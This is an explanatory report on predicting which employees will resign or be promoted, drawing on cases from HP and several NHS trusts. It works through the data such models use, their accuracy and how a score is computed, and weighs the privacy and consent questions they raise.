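# Predicting which employees will leave or be promoted: privacy, fairness and consent

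## What attrition and promotion scores are, and who uses them

People analytics is the use of data about employees to describe, predict or guide decisions about them. Much of it is working out totals, such as how many nurses left last year or how much a department spends on overtime. It also includes predictions about named people, such as attrition and promotion scores. An attrition score, which employers often call a flight risk score, is a model's estimate of how likely an employee is to leave within a set period, often a year. A promotion score is a model's estimate of how likely an employee is to be promoted, or how suitable they are for promotion.

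In human resources (HR), attrition means employees leaving, whether voluntarily, by resigning, or involuntarily, because the employer ends the job. Attrition scores mostly concern resignations. SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, describes the usual method, in which an algorithm compares current staff with the patterns of people who left voluntarily. A promotion score can work the same way, by comparing current staff with people who were promoted.

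Employers want attrition scores because resignations cost money. The employer has to advertise the post, interview and train a replacement, and cover the work in the meantime. A manager who learns of a problem only when the employee resigns can usually do little to keep them. Promotion scores are meant to save time. In a large company, hundreds of managers may write up cases for a promotion round, and committees have to read them all. A model that sorted the clear cases would save much of that reading. Google's analysts built one with roughly this aim.

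Good managers have long wondered who might leave and who is ready for promotion. Unlike a manager's hunches, attrition and promotion scores cover the whole workforce at once, stay on file, and can be seen by people who have never met the employee.

An attrition prediction can also describe a group rather than a named employee. *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks* (Maurer, 2019) quotes the data analytics specialist Scott Mondore, who describes a flight risk model as a way to find the characteristics, demographics and attitudes most strongly related to leaving. An employer can stop there. If the model shows that people who spend three years in the same grade tend to leave, the employer can change the grades without scoring individuals. Most of the privacy and fairness problems begin when an employer chooses to identify individual employees, which SHRM counts among the pitfalls of these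 tools.

### One employee's score

Dana, a hypothetical payroll clerk, has worked for her employer for four years. She got her last raise 26 months ago, has a good performance rating, and got a new manager in the spring. Each of these facts is a feature, an input to the model.

To build the model, the employer's analysts take the records of everyone on the payroll at some earlier date and label each one "resigned within twelve months" or "stayed". The label is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The software then searches for combinations of features that were more common among the people who resigned. Finally, the analysts enter Dana's current record, and the model produces a number, such as 34 percent.

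If the model is good, that number means about a third of past employees with records like Dana's resigned within the year. It doesn't show Dana's own plans, such as whether she has just taken out a mortgage near the office or signed with a competitor.

Managers cannot do much with a few thousand percentages, so the employer picks a threshold and flags every employee who scores above it. If the threshold is 30 percent, Dana is flagged as "at risk", although the model estimates that she is about twice as likely to stay as to leave. If she stays, the flag was a false positive. If the threshold is 40 percent, Dana is not flagged, and if she then resigns, she is a false negative, a leaver the model missed. Lowering the threshold identifies more leavers but also wrongly flags more people who would have stayed. No model separates leavers from stayers perfectly, so the employer has to choose which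 mistake to make more often.

The two mistakes also affect different people. When the model misses a leaver, the employer pays for a replacement. When it wrongly flags Dana, the result depends on her manager, who might give her a raise she had not asked for. Or her manager might use the prediction, which Dana has never heard of, to give the last place on a training course to somebody who seems more likely to stay. A promotion score, by contrast, would hurt her if it were wrongly low.

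### Hewlett-Packard, 2011

Two analysts at Hewlett-Packard (HP), Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, began building such a system in 2011. They worked in a 1,700-person analytics group in Bangalore and scored every HP employee, more than 330,000 people. Eric Siegel, a machine learning consultant, described their work in *Predictive Analytics* (2013), written for INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

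Halder and Dey compiled two years of the personnel records any large employer keeps, including salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, and marked whether each person had quit. Much of what the model found was unsurprising. People with higher salaries, more raises and improving ratings were less likely to leave. So were people who had rotated between jobs, which Siegel attributes to the repetitive nature of some of the work.

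Across HP as a whole, promotions were associated with a lower risk of leaving. The analysts were surprised to find the opposite in one team of about 300 people, who managed the pay of HP's salespeople around the world. Employees there with more promotions were more likely to quit, unless they had also received a more significant pay rise. One possible explanation is that a better title makes a person more attractive to other employers, and a title without the money gives them a reason to look. Another is that ambitious people may be more likely both to win promotions and to leave. The evidence is thin, because even if the whole team had lost 20 percent of its members a year, the high rate that HP reported for some regions, two years of records would include only about 120 leavers. But the finding does show that a rule that holds for a company can fail for a team inside it, which matters if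 the company applies one model to everybody.

HP scored employees to reduce the cost of replacing those who left. It estimated that the scores could save $300 million worldwide in replacement costs and lost productivity, or about $900 for each person scored, if managers used them well. HP also credited the scores with helping to cut turnover in the sales compensation team, and reported that the 40 percent of staff with the highest scores included 75 percent of those who would quit.

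Most of the employees with scores did not know they had them. "The employees are not aware of this model," Halder told Siegel. HP kept the scores confidential, sharing them with only a few high-level managers. Halder defended the model by saying HP had designed it to prompt changes that would make people less likely to leave, not to penalise anyone.

That defence has some merit, since a leak would have hurt the people on the list most. But confidentiality protects an employee from her colleagues, not from the managers who decide her pay, and the designers' intentions do not bind those managers. An employee who does not know about the score also cannot point out errors in the record behind it, such as a missing entry for her last raise.

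Siegel argues in the INFORMS article that the modelling itself does not invade privacy, because it looks for patterns across many records and does not inspect any one of them. He accepts that this changes when the company applies those patterns to an individual. The employer then holds what he calls "speculative data", an estimate of what someone will do, alongside facts such as salary. He reports the worry that a wrong score could mark an employee as disloyal. The distinction between learning a pattern and applying it is sound, but HP did both, so it offered HP's employees little comfort.

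### Royal Berkshire, 2026

Fifteen years later, the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust had a similar tool, and this time its makers publicised it. The trust runs hospitals in southern England as part of Britain's National Health Service and employs around 7,500 people. According to the University of Reading's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (2026), a team from the university and the trust built the tool to estimate how likely staff are to resign and identify the factors behind each person's risk. It won a prize at the UK's National AI Awards in June 2026.

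The reasons for building it would have been familiar at HP, with patients added. High turnover disrupts care and drives up spending on recruitment and temporary staff, and managers at the trust often learned of a problem only after someone had decided to leave. The emphasis on explanation is newer. Shixuan Wang, the Reading professor who brought the data analytics expertise to the project, said of the model that "it shows managers why, so they can act early". (HP's managers had something of the kind as well: Halder spoke of the story the report told about each employee.)

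An explanation of a score is more useful to a manager than the number alone, but it also reveals more about the employee. The factors it lists explain how the tool reached the score, and they may differ from the employee's own reasons for wanting to leave. If a long gap since her last raise increases Dana's attrition score, the tool will list that gap even if she is unhappy because of her new manager.

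Efosa Udinmwen reported in TechRadar's *A tool that can predict staff resignations at the NHS* that employment decisions stay with people, and named accuracy, trust and privacy among the things that will determine whether such tools spread. There is no public information on this tool's accuracy. The University of Reading release gives no error rate and no turnover figures from before and after the tool was introduced. It also leaves out what the trust told the 7,500 people whose records the model uses. The trust may well have informed them internally, but neither it nor the university appears to have published a notice to staff about the tool or an evaluation of it. Fergus Bruce, who runs the awards, praised the winners for demonstrating tangible value, but there are no public figures to support that praise for this tool.

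At least one other trust besides Royal Berkshire does this. NHS SBS's *Workforce Analytics*, a supplier's account of its work with Medway NHS Foundation Trust in Kent, advertises a service that predicts which individual employees are at increased risk of leaving, "with 95% accuracy". That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because most staff stay in any given year, and a model that predicted that nobody would leave would also be right about most of them.

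### How common the scores are

Nobody has measured this properly. There are plenty of large percentages in circulation, and nearly all of them count something else.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of managerial tasks such as assigning work and evaluating or disciplining workers. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, draws on a survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. A later OECD brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90 percent of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

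Those numbers are high because the definition is broad. It includes software that only collects data about workers, so a firm that records working hours digitally counts as an adopter. The OECD asked about 15 uses, including drawing up rosters, tracking location, detecting fatigue, setting targets and keeping a performance leaderboard, but not predicting who will resign or be promoted. The closest category is evaluation, which covers targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards. In that category, the European average drops to 35 percent and Japan's figure to 11 percent, while the United States stays at 90 percent.

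Workers give lower figures than managers do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, analysed a survey of 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries from late 2024 and early 2025. Among EU workers, 24 percent had their working hours allocated automatically, 21 percent had their tasks allocated automatically, and 12 percent were ranked against their colleagues by software. Part of the gap arises because the study counts monitoring separately from management. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, also found that EU-wide surveys measure adoption inconsistently, and added that most current tools assist managers rather than decide for them.

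None of the eight practices in the workers' survey is a prediction of leaving or promotion. Adding one would be hard because people can only report what they know about. Most of HP's 330,000 workers would have answered no to a question about attrition scores in 2013. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues concede that their monitoring figures may be too low for the same reason, since only about half of respondents said that their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring.

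In December 2025, SHRM surveyed HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (1,908 according to the main text, 1,722 according to the methodology note) and found that 39 percent had AI somewhere in their HR function. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27 percent. A 2026 survey of US employers by the law firm Littler Mendelson found a higher overall figure, 54 percent, according to HR Dive. The 39 and 54 percent figures cover AI of every kind, including software that drafts job advertisements or schedules interviews, so they don't show how many employers predict who will leave or be promoted.

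The closest thing to a count of attrition scoring is in *State of People Analytics 2025-26* (2025), a report by HR.com, an online community for HR professionals. Seventeen percent of respondents used AI to predict workforce outcomes such as "attrition, performance, risk". There were only 201 respondents, so 17 percent is about 34 people. Most respondents were in the United States, and the report had sponsors. The figure may overstate the use of attrition scoring because it combines three predictions, or understate it because analysts can also produce usable attrition scores with statistical methods that few people would call AI.

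HR.com also found that 37 percent often or always used people analytics to forecast needs or risks such as attrition and hiring gaps. But an organisation can forecast that a department will lose ten people without scoring any one of them, so this figure doesn't show how many score individual employees. The practice is probably becoming more common. The share of respondents who used no AI in people analytics fell from 60 percent to 26 percent in a year, though some of that drop may come from who happened to answer. The *State of People Analytics 2025-26* also recommends attrition modelling as a pilot project for organisations that are new to AI.

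No figure of even that quality exists for promotion scores. SHRM placed talent management, which usually includes promotion and succession, among the areas of HR where AI had made the least progress. Senior HR leaders who were asked what they would like AI to do for them mentioned predictive modelling and analysing succession risks. People tend to wish for what they do not yet have, so promotion scoring is probably rarer than attrition scoring, but these answers are weak evidence for that.

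## The data: personnel records, messages and colleagues' behaviour

HP built its attrition scores from ordinary personnel records, but many models use more than that. In 2020 SHRM listed the typical inputs, including time since the last promotion, changes in performance ratings, engagement, absence, commuting time and activity on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. Researchers have also examined who emails whom and the words people use for signs that an employee will leave.

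Using pay records for prediction intrudes very little on employees' privacy, because the employer created the records. Reading an employee's email about a sick parent is highly intrusive, since it was written for one person. Most other inputs fall between these two. It is harder to judge how intrusive it is to use colleagues' behaviour, because the employee being scored never supplied that data.

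### Personnel records

*Machine Learning Applied to NHS Electronic Staff Records* (Milsom, Zasada and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed public accounts of what ordinary staff records can predict. It covers 8,753 people who worked between March 2018 and March 2024 at Ashford and St. Peter's, an NHS trust with two hospitals just outside London. The researchers excluded people who had died or been made redundant, and junior doctors on rotation, who change posts every 6 to 12 months anyway. For each person employed on 31 March of a given year, they recorded whether that person had left by the following 31 March. Most people appear in several years, so this produced 48,293 observations. About 11 percent of staff left in an average year. Retirement is not among the listed exclusions, so the leavers presumably include retirees as well as people who resigned.

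The model had ten features. Six described the employee: age, salary, length of service, full-time or part-time contract, miles from home to work, and days of sickness absence in the past year. The other four described the context: the year, the share of unfilled posts in the employee's unit, and the line manager's time in post and days of training. The researchers trained the model on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. To see each feature's effect, they varied it while holding the others fixed and observed how the predicted chance of leaving changed.

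Length of service mattered most, followed by age and then distance from home. New staff were the most likely to leave, and younger and older staff were more likely to leave than those in between. The predicted chance of leaving jumped at a distance of about five miles, which probably reflects transport around these two hospitals and would be different elsewhere. Distance affected doctors less, perhaps because they can more easily afford the journey.

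Across the whole staff, vacancies made little difference to the chance of leaving, and for nurses, midwives, administrators and facilities staff they made almost none. But doctors became markedly more likely to leave as more posts in their unit stood empty. Milsom and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel understaffing more because they carry overall clinical responsibility. They also point out that where hospitals are short of doctors, a doctor who wants to leave can easily find another job.

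None of these features is a secret from the employer. Dana, the payroll clerk, gave her employer her home address when she joined, so that it could send her letters. In an attrition model the same address becomes a number of miles and, past some point, a reason to expect her to leave. It can also bring in things she would rather keep to herself. George LaRocque, an HR technology analyst whom SHRM interviewed, described an employee who is going through a difficult time, moves in with a friend or relative, and so adds 30 minutes to the commute. LaRocque's point was that the model would wrongly flag this person. But the flag would also show that something had changed at home. (An address can be a proxy for ethnicity too, which matters for the error rates of different groups.)

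The researchers at Ashford and St. Peter's recommended recruiting more people who live nearby, which doesn't require scoring individual employees. They called their model unsuitable for predictions about individual members of staff and compared it to car insurers' models, which identify what raises a risk but do badly at forecasting what will happen to a particular driver. The tool at Royal Berkshire does make predictions about individual members of staff, though perhaps with better data or a better model.

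### Surveys and absence

Employers can learn things from staff surveys that payroll records don't show, such as whether people trust their manager. But surveys have well-known faults as evidence about who will leave. Milsom and colleagues list subjective answers, survey fatigue, low completion rates and a bias towards recent events. They also note that surveys usually measure the intention to leave rather than actual departures.

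Surveys are still useful for understanding a whole workforce. King's College London's *Staff engagement could be key to reducing turnover in NHS* describes a study that found nurses were more likely to stay at hospitals that looked after their wellbeing, recognised good work and acted on their feedback. A University of Leicester team is working with the city's hospitals to analyse staff surveys and other workforce data with AI, partly to help reduce turnover.

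An employer can learn from a survey that feedback matters to nurses without knowing how any one nurse answered. To use survey answers in an individual's attrition score, though, the employer has to link them to her name. Suppose Dana writes that she is unhappy with her new manager, hoping that somebody will step in. If her answer raises her own score instead, she has been exposed, and perhaps punished, for being candid. Employees who suspected this would start giving safe answers, making the survey less useful for both improving the workplace and predicting resignations.

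Employees have even less choice about absence records, which an employer needs to calculate sick pay and arrange cover. At Ashford and St. Peter's, the predicted chance of leaving rose a little with any sick leave and again at about eight days in a year. The trust starts formal sickness management at ten days, so Milsom and colleagues suggest offering support sooner, after even a few days' absence. That would be a kind use of the finding, but a manager who receives a high score with "sickness absence" among the reasons still learns something about the employee's health.

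The reason for an absence is more sensitive than its length, and it can also be a better predictor. Kelly, Stoye and Warner (2022), cited by Milsom and colleagues, found that NHS nurses and midwives who took three days off within a month for mental health reasons were 27 percent more likely to leave the hospital sector than colleagues who took no time off. For consultants, the figure was 58 percent. An employer that wanted the most accurate model would therefore be tempted to include the diagnosis, or the reason the employee gave HR instead.

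### Career profiles outside the company

Employers can also buy predictions that use none of their own records. *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (Berzon, 2022), a United States federal appeals court opinion, describes one such product. hiQ, a data analytics company, used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles. Its Keeper product used this information to identify the employees at greatest risk of being recruited away. hiQ's stated aim was to let employers offer those people bonuses or chances to develop their careers.

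LinkedIn members can choose a "Do Not Broadcast" option, which stops LinkedIn from notifying their connections when they update their profiles. More than 50 million members had used it at some point, including about 20 percent of the active users who updated their profiles in the year to July 2017. But the new information still appears on the profile, where a bot can copy it. If an employee adds new skills to her profile, she can keep the update out of her colleagues' feeds, but her employer can still learn of it through a company like hiQ.

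Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, studied 87,070 people in information technology who had worked at 753 companies. They combined career profiles from a large American networking site with the companies' published accounts. The data they used included education, job title, city, the number of past job changes, and the average time with each previous employer. Of the 100 people they ranked most likely to change employer within six months, 64 did so, compared with 7 percent of everyone in the test.

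That result probably overstates how well the method works. Liu and Ge had profiles from March 2017, after the period they were predicting, and used them to reconstruct each person's career as it stood in earlier months. People often update their profiles late. AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets*, note that some wait months or even years, perhaps to hide a dismissal or to make sure a new job works out. An employer making live predictions would have had less complete profiles.

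The profiles did not give people's gender, so Liu and Ge used software to guess it from first names. They justify the feature partly by saying that women often reduce their hours or interrupt their careers for family reasons such as having children. A woman who has put nothing about her family online can therefore get a different score based on data about other women.

Liu and Ge had recruiters in mind as users, as well as employers, because recruiters waste time on well-qualified people who don't want to move. A high score might bring Dana a job offer if a recruiter saw it, but lose her a place on a training course if her manager did.

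### Who emails whom

Message metadata records who wrote to whom and when, but not what they wrote. Analysts can use it to draw a network of the workplace, with a line between any two people who exchange messages, and then measure how central each person is and whether she belongs to a tightly connected group. AlKetbi and colleagues review earlier research in which employees at the edge of such networks, or with ties to people who had already left, were more likely to leave themselves. They add that studies of internal communication networks report better predictions when the model includes these network features.

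Metadata is usually less intrusive than message content. But an employer would still learn a good deal from a run of messages between an employee and the occupational health nurse or union representative, even without reading them. Analysts can also recover facts from metadata that nobody meant to record there. In the email study described below, the researchers used the company's mailing lists to work out who had been promoted and which department people belonged to.

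### What the emails say

In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) also had the text of the messages: 10.24 million internal emails that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology company exchanged between 2009 and 2014. They used these to calculate each employee's "cultural fit" every month, meaning how closely their writing style matched that of the colleagues they emailed.

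They measured style with a standard dictionary that sorts words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations, swear words and words about family. Comparing categories instead of individual words helps separate style from subject. Two people fixing the same customer's problem will use the same technical terms, but one may swear while the other doesn't.

For each employee and month, the software calculates the share of each category in the messages she sent, *O*, and in the messages she received, *I*. It averages the two to get *M*, and measures how far each one is from that average. The formula for fit is:

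Cultural fit = −ln JS(*O*, *I*)

JS(*O*, *I*) = ½ KL(*O*, *M*) + ½ KL(*I*, *M*), where *M* = ½ (*O* + *I*)

KL(*O*, *M*) = the sum, over all categories, of *O* × log₂(*O* / *M*)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. Because of the minus sign in the first line, a smaller divergence gives a higher fit.

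Suppose there are only two categories, swear words and everything else. In one month, swear words make up 2 percent of the words Dana sends and 8 percent of the words she receives. Averaging the two gives 5 percent swear words and 95 percent everything else.

- For the messages she sent, 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.05) + 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.95) is about 0.0175.
- For the messages she received, 0.08 × log₂(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × log₂(0.92/0.95) is about 0.0117.
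- Half the sum of the two is about 0.015, which gives a cultural fit of about 4.2.

If Dana raised her swearing to 6 percent, the divergence would drop to about 0.001 and her fit would rise to 6.8. Her fit would be 4.2 again if she were at 8 percent and her colleagues at 2, because the formula measures how far her rate is from theirs, not how much she swears.

Srivastava and colleagues found that employees with higher fit at the company they studied were more likely to be promoted and less likely to be forced out. They estimated that a junior employee with high fit, at the 95th percentile, had a 48 percent chance of promotion to a managerial job by the end of the third year. That was 1.5 times the chance at median fit (roughly 32 percent) and 2.7 times the chance at low fit, the 5th percentile (roughly 18 percent). The difference in the chance of being forced out was larger. An employee with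 low fit had a 46 percent chance of being forced out within three years, four times the chance at median fit.

Those percentages come from statistical models of one company, and the main analysis of departures included only 68 people whom the company asked to leave and 56 who resigned. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Colleagues may favour people who write as they do, but someone who expects a promotion may also start to write more like the people she hopes to join. Srivastava and colleagues accept that both may happen.

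People who resigned followed a different path from those the company forced out. Their fit at first rose as it did for those who stayed, but it peaked about halfway through their time at the company and then fell. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign of weakening attachment, because these employees had shown that they could write like their colleagues and later stopped.

The study did not test this as an early warning for employers, though it looks ideal for that use. To compare people who had stayed for different lengths of time, the researchers put each leaver on a scale from 0, the month of arrival, to 1, the month of departure, which is possible only once the person has gone. A manager who sees Dana's fit drop in October does not know whether she is going to leave or has just had a dull month. The researchers also did not report what share of such drops ended in a resignation.

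The researchers were careful about privacy. They bought secure servers, installed them at the company, and removed all messages to or from outsiders and the company's lawyers. After the software had counted the words, they deleted the text of the messages and everything that identified employees, since a study of cultural fit doesn't need names. An employer could copy most of these precautions, but it would have to keep employees' identities, because a manager can't use an attrition score without knowing whose it is.

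Deleting the text also does not remove everything sensitive. When Srivastava and colleagues checked which categories best explained the differences in fit, swearing came first, followed by religion and family. Anger, sadness, the body and health were also among the 19 categories that mattered. The researchers took this as a sign that the measure captured real norms about what people may bring up at work. It also means that an employee who mentions her faith or illness more often than her colleagues do can score lower on fit for that reason, even if nobody reads the emails.

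### What colleagues reveal

Half of the fit formula depends on other people's words. If Dana's colleagues begin to swear more, her fit changes even though she writes as before. She could not correct this by being careful in her own emails.

Colleagues' departures can affect a score in the same way. AlKetbi and colleagues studied 121,883 finance professionals at 4,979 firms in Hong Kong, using the public register of people licensed to work in the industry. The register shows who worked where and when, and nobody who needs a licence can opt out of it. The researchers counted two people as peers if they had worked at the same firm at the same time, and gave more weight to pairs who had overlapped for longer. They tried to predict, month by month, whose employment would end.

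To account for peers, the researchers added a weighted average of colleagues' features to each person's record. Suppose Dana has three colleagues, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, who have worked for six, two and one firms. The average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The model's data on Dana now includes a figure that indicates frequent job changes, even if she has never worked anywhere else.

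When more than 30 percent of a person's peers had left in the previous six months, her own chance of leaving in the next month was 23 percent higher than the baseline. This relative increase is small in absolute terms. An average of 2.3 percent of people left each month, so a 23 percent increase would bring the figure to about 2.8 percent.

AlKetbi and colleagues call this contagion, which suggests that one departure causes the next. This can happen when a colleague who leaves for a better job shows the others that better jobs exist, or when the people who stay have to do her work. But a firm that is failing, or has a terrible boss, can also lose many people at once without any of them influencing the others. Half the firms in the data had 21 employees or fewer, where 30 percent means six or seven people at most, so some of these may have been small firms in trouble. Which explanation is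 right makes no difference to the prediction, but it matters to the employee, because her score may go up because of her employer's failings.

With the same algorithm, adding the peer data improved the predictions by about 21 percent on a standard measure of ranking. The researchers report a 30 percent gain, but they compare two different algorithms, and only the better one had the peer data.

Other studies also link an employee's chance of leaving to other people's departures. Liu and Ge included the characteristics of people who had recently left jobs similar to the employee's. Research described by King's College London found that hospitals that kept their senior nurses also kept more of their doctors. At Ashford and St. Peter's, empty posts in a doctor's own unit raised the doctor's predicted chance of leaving. Some of those posts had presumably been left by colleagues who resigned.

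Every score also depends on other people in a more basic way. If Dana had her own record removed from the training data, the model would hardly change, and it could still score her. An employee can therefore guard her own information closely and still have her prospects estimated from everyone else's. This report later considers whether her agreement means much in these circumstances.

### Whether prediction invades privacy

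Eric Siegel holds that the modelling does not itself invade privacy, and he adds in the INFORMS article that outlawing prediction would be like forbidding deduction. The comparison has some merit. If Dana comes to work in a suit and takes two long lunches in a week, her manager may well conclude that she is going to interviews. Few people would say that he had invaded her privacy, and it is not obvious why software should be forbidden to draw the same conclusion.

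One reply is that Dana knows a suit suggests an interview, and she can change at the station if she wants to keep it secret. She can't control in the same way what a model infers from her address, her sick days and the careers of several thousand former colleagues, because she can't tell which of these facts give her away. On this view, privacy includes being able to decide when to tell people something, and an inference can take that decision away even if every fact behind it was properly obtained. Siegel calls what a prediction can reveal "unvolunteered truths".

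Pregnancy is the clearest case. Siegel gives the example of the American retailer Target, which used customers' data to predict which of them were pregnant. He quotes an online commentator who said that a woman whose job is insecure might lose $20,000 for the birth, $10,000 to $50,000 in disability payments, and perhaps the job itself if her pregnancy were disclosed. None of the studies described here tried to predict pregnancy. But an attrition model might reveal it without anyone intending it, if women who left after having a child had tended to take more short absences in the months before. The manager would see only a raised score, with "absence" as the reason, but might guess that the employee was pregnant.

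This view explains pregnancy and illness well, because the employee knows these facts and has chosen not to share them. It explains most attrition scores less well. Dana may have a score of 34 percent without ever having thought about leaving, and then the model has no secret to reveal. A model as weak as the one at Ashford and St. Peter's is also wrong about individuals too often to reveal much about their intentions, so this objection is stronger against more accurate models. A false score can still harm Dana, but the harm is more like that of a false rumour than that of an exposed secret.

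The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy applies whether or not the prediction is right. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy is the flow of information in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from, rather than secrecy or control over information. Judging a flow means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is still true, but the doctor has violated the patient's privacy because the recipient and the terms have changed.

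Under this account, some inputs to an attrition score are objectionable and others are not. If an employer sees from Dana's pay history that she has had no raise for 26 months, it is using pay records to make a decision about pay, and few employees would object. Her survey answers are different, because she gave them so that the employer would improve the workplace, perhaps on a promise of confidentiality. Her sickness record is different too, because she expected it to affect her sick pay, not a manager's view of her loyalty. She would be even less likely to expect an email telling a colleague about her religion to count towards a score.

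Nissenbaum's account also leads to a different conclusion from the court's in the LinkedIn case. LinkedIn had argued that hiQ's copying threatened its members' privacy. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2022), the court found little evidence that people with public profiles expect privacy, or that they often choose "Do Not Broadcast" to hide a job search from their employer. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, and its finding is reasonable on the evidence it had then, since people may use the option simply to avoid bothering their contacts. But for Nissenbaum, making information public does not settle whether a later use of it violates privacy, so someone who posts her skills for recruiters to find has not thereby agreed to a product that warns her employer she may leave.

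Colleagues' data is difficult for this account, as it is for the others. Everyone in the office knows that two of Dana's teammates have resigned, and HR is entitled to know it too, so nothing has gone to the wrong person. But the model uses that information about her teammates to produce a score for Dana. The most promising answer is to treat the score as new information, with its own norms about who may receive it and what they may do with it, even when there was nothing wrong with the input data.

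The norms of a workplace are harder to define. Employers have always kept files on their staff, and many would say that analysing them is part of running an organisation. Milsom and colleagues did not ask employees at Ashford and St. Peter's for consent, arguing that the analysis fell within the trust's "routine and expected operation" and produced no new reports on identifiable people. That is a fair argument for an anonymised study. But if the norm is only whatever employers usually do, scoring everyone becomes acceptable as soon as it becomes common. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes and values of its setting at least as well as the old one did. An attrition score might pass that test if it led to overdue raises, and fail it if it made people afraid to take sick leave or answer a survey honestly. Either way, the employer could not call the practice expected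 if most of the people being scored did not know about it, as at HP.

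## How a score is computed and how often it is right

Once an employer has chosen which data to use, a model turns them into a score. One of the simplest methods is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone with a calculator can follow the arithmetic and see where the "reasons" for a score come from.

### A score worked out by hand

Suppose Dana's employer uses three features: the years since an employee's last raise, the number of people who recently left her team, and the distance from her home to work. The weights below are invented, but the form is standard.

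Log-odds of leaving = −2.5 + 0.4 × years since last raise + 0.3 × recent team departures + 0.02 × km from home

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. Log-odds can also be any number, and each value corresponds to exactly one probability.

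Dana has gone three years without a raise. Two of her teammates recently resigned, and she lives 20 km from the office.

−2.5 + (0.4 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.02 × 20) = −0.3

Her odds of leaving are e^−0.3, or 0.74. Dividing 0.74 by 1.74 gives a 43 percent chance.

In a real model, the software searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. A weight of 0.4 means that each extra year without a raise multiplies anyone's odds of leaving by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The change in percentage depends on the person's starting probability. Another year without a raise would take Dana from 43 to 52 percent, but a colleague at 17 percent only to 23.

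### Where the reasons come from

The Royal Berkshire tool shows managers the factors behind each person's risk. Software can produce such a list from a logistic regression by comparing the employee with an average colleague. Suppose that colleague had a raise one year ago, has seen one teammate leave, and lives 10 km away. Her log-odds are −1.6, which is a 17 percent chance of leaving. Her log-odds and Dana's differ by 1.3, and each feature's share of that gap is the difference between the two women's values for the feature, multiplied by its weight.

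| Feature | Dana | Average colleague | Difference × weight | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since last raise | 3 | 1 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 62% |
| Recent team departures | 2 | 1 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 23% |
| Km from home | 20 | 10 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 15% |

The manager would see "no raise for three years" at the top of the list.

The split uses log-odds because a feature's effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the features are changed. If we start with the average colleague and change only the years since her raise, the chance of leaving rises 14 points, from 17 to 31 percent. If we change the other two features first, the same change adds 18 points, from 25 to 43 percent.

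More complicated models have no single weight for each feature, so analysts often use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features could be added. The method comes from a branch of game theory about dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants*, applied it to the records of an Italian financial company. They argue that older measures show only that a feature matters, whereas SHAP also shows whether a higher value makes leaving more or less likely.

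The list of reasons still depends on whom Dana is compared with. If nobody in payroll has had a raise for three years and she is compared with the rest of payroll, her lack of a raise no longer appears on the list, although her score is still 43 percent.

Overlapping features can also make the explanation of a score less useful. Liu and Ge applied a version of SHAP to one person who had changed employer. The number of times this person had changed position pushed the prediction strongly towards leaving, while the number of times they had changed employer pushed it towards staying. A new employer usually means a new position, so the two counts partly measure the same thing, and it's hard to see what a manager could learn from them.

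Language models can also make the same prediction but give different reasons for it. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same description of a woman in her thirties in a low-paid, entry-level sales job, and both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest factor, while Sonnet 4.5 gave the combination of low pay and a junior job for someone of her age with a degree. A manager might respond to the first answer by helping her settle in and to the second by looking at her pay.

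A reason given for a score may not be a cause of leaving, even if it is stable and sensible. The weight of 0.4 means that people who had waited longer for a raise left more often. They may have left because of the money, but managers may also withhold raises from people they would like to see go, or from people who have already lost interest and begun looking elsewhere. In those cases the missing raise is a sign that the person is likely to leave, and paying Dana more might not keep her.

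The score can't show whether a raise would persuade Dana to stay. If she got one tomorrow, her years since the last raise would drop to zero and her score would fall from 43 to 18 percent, even if she had already signed a contract with a competitor.

The SHAP results in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* (Yin, Lu and Mei, 2026) pointed to overtime, the working environment and commuting. Yin, Lu and Mei describe the remedies these results suggest as hypotheses, not validated interventions.

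### Predicting when people leave

A model that predicts whether someone will leave within twelve months counts a person who leaves in month 13 as having stayed. It also can't use the record of somebody hired four months ago, because nobody knows yet whether she will stay a full year. Survival models, which are also used in medicine to study how long patients live, avoid both problems.

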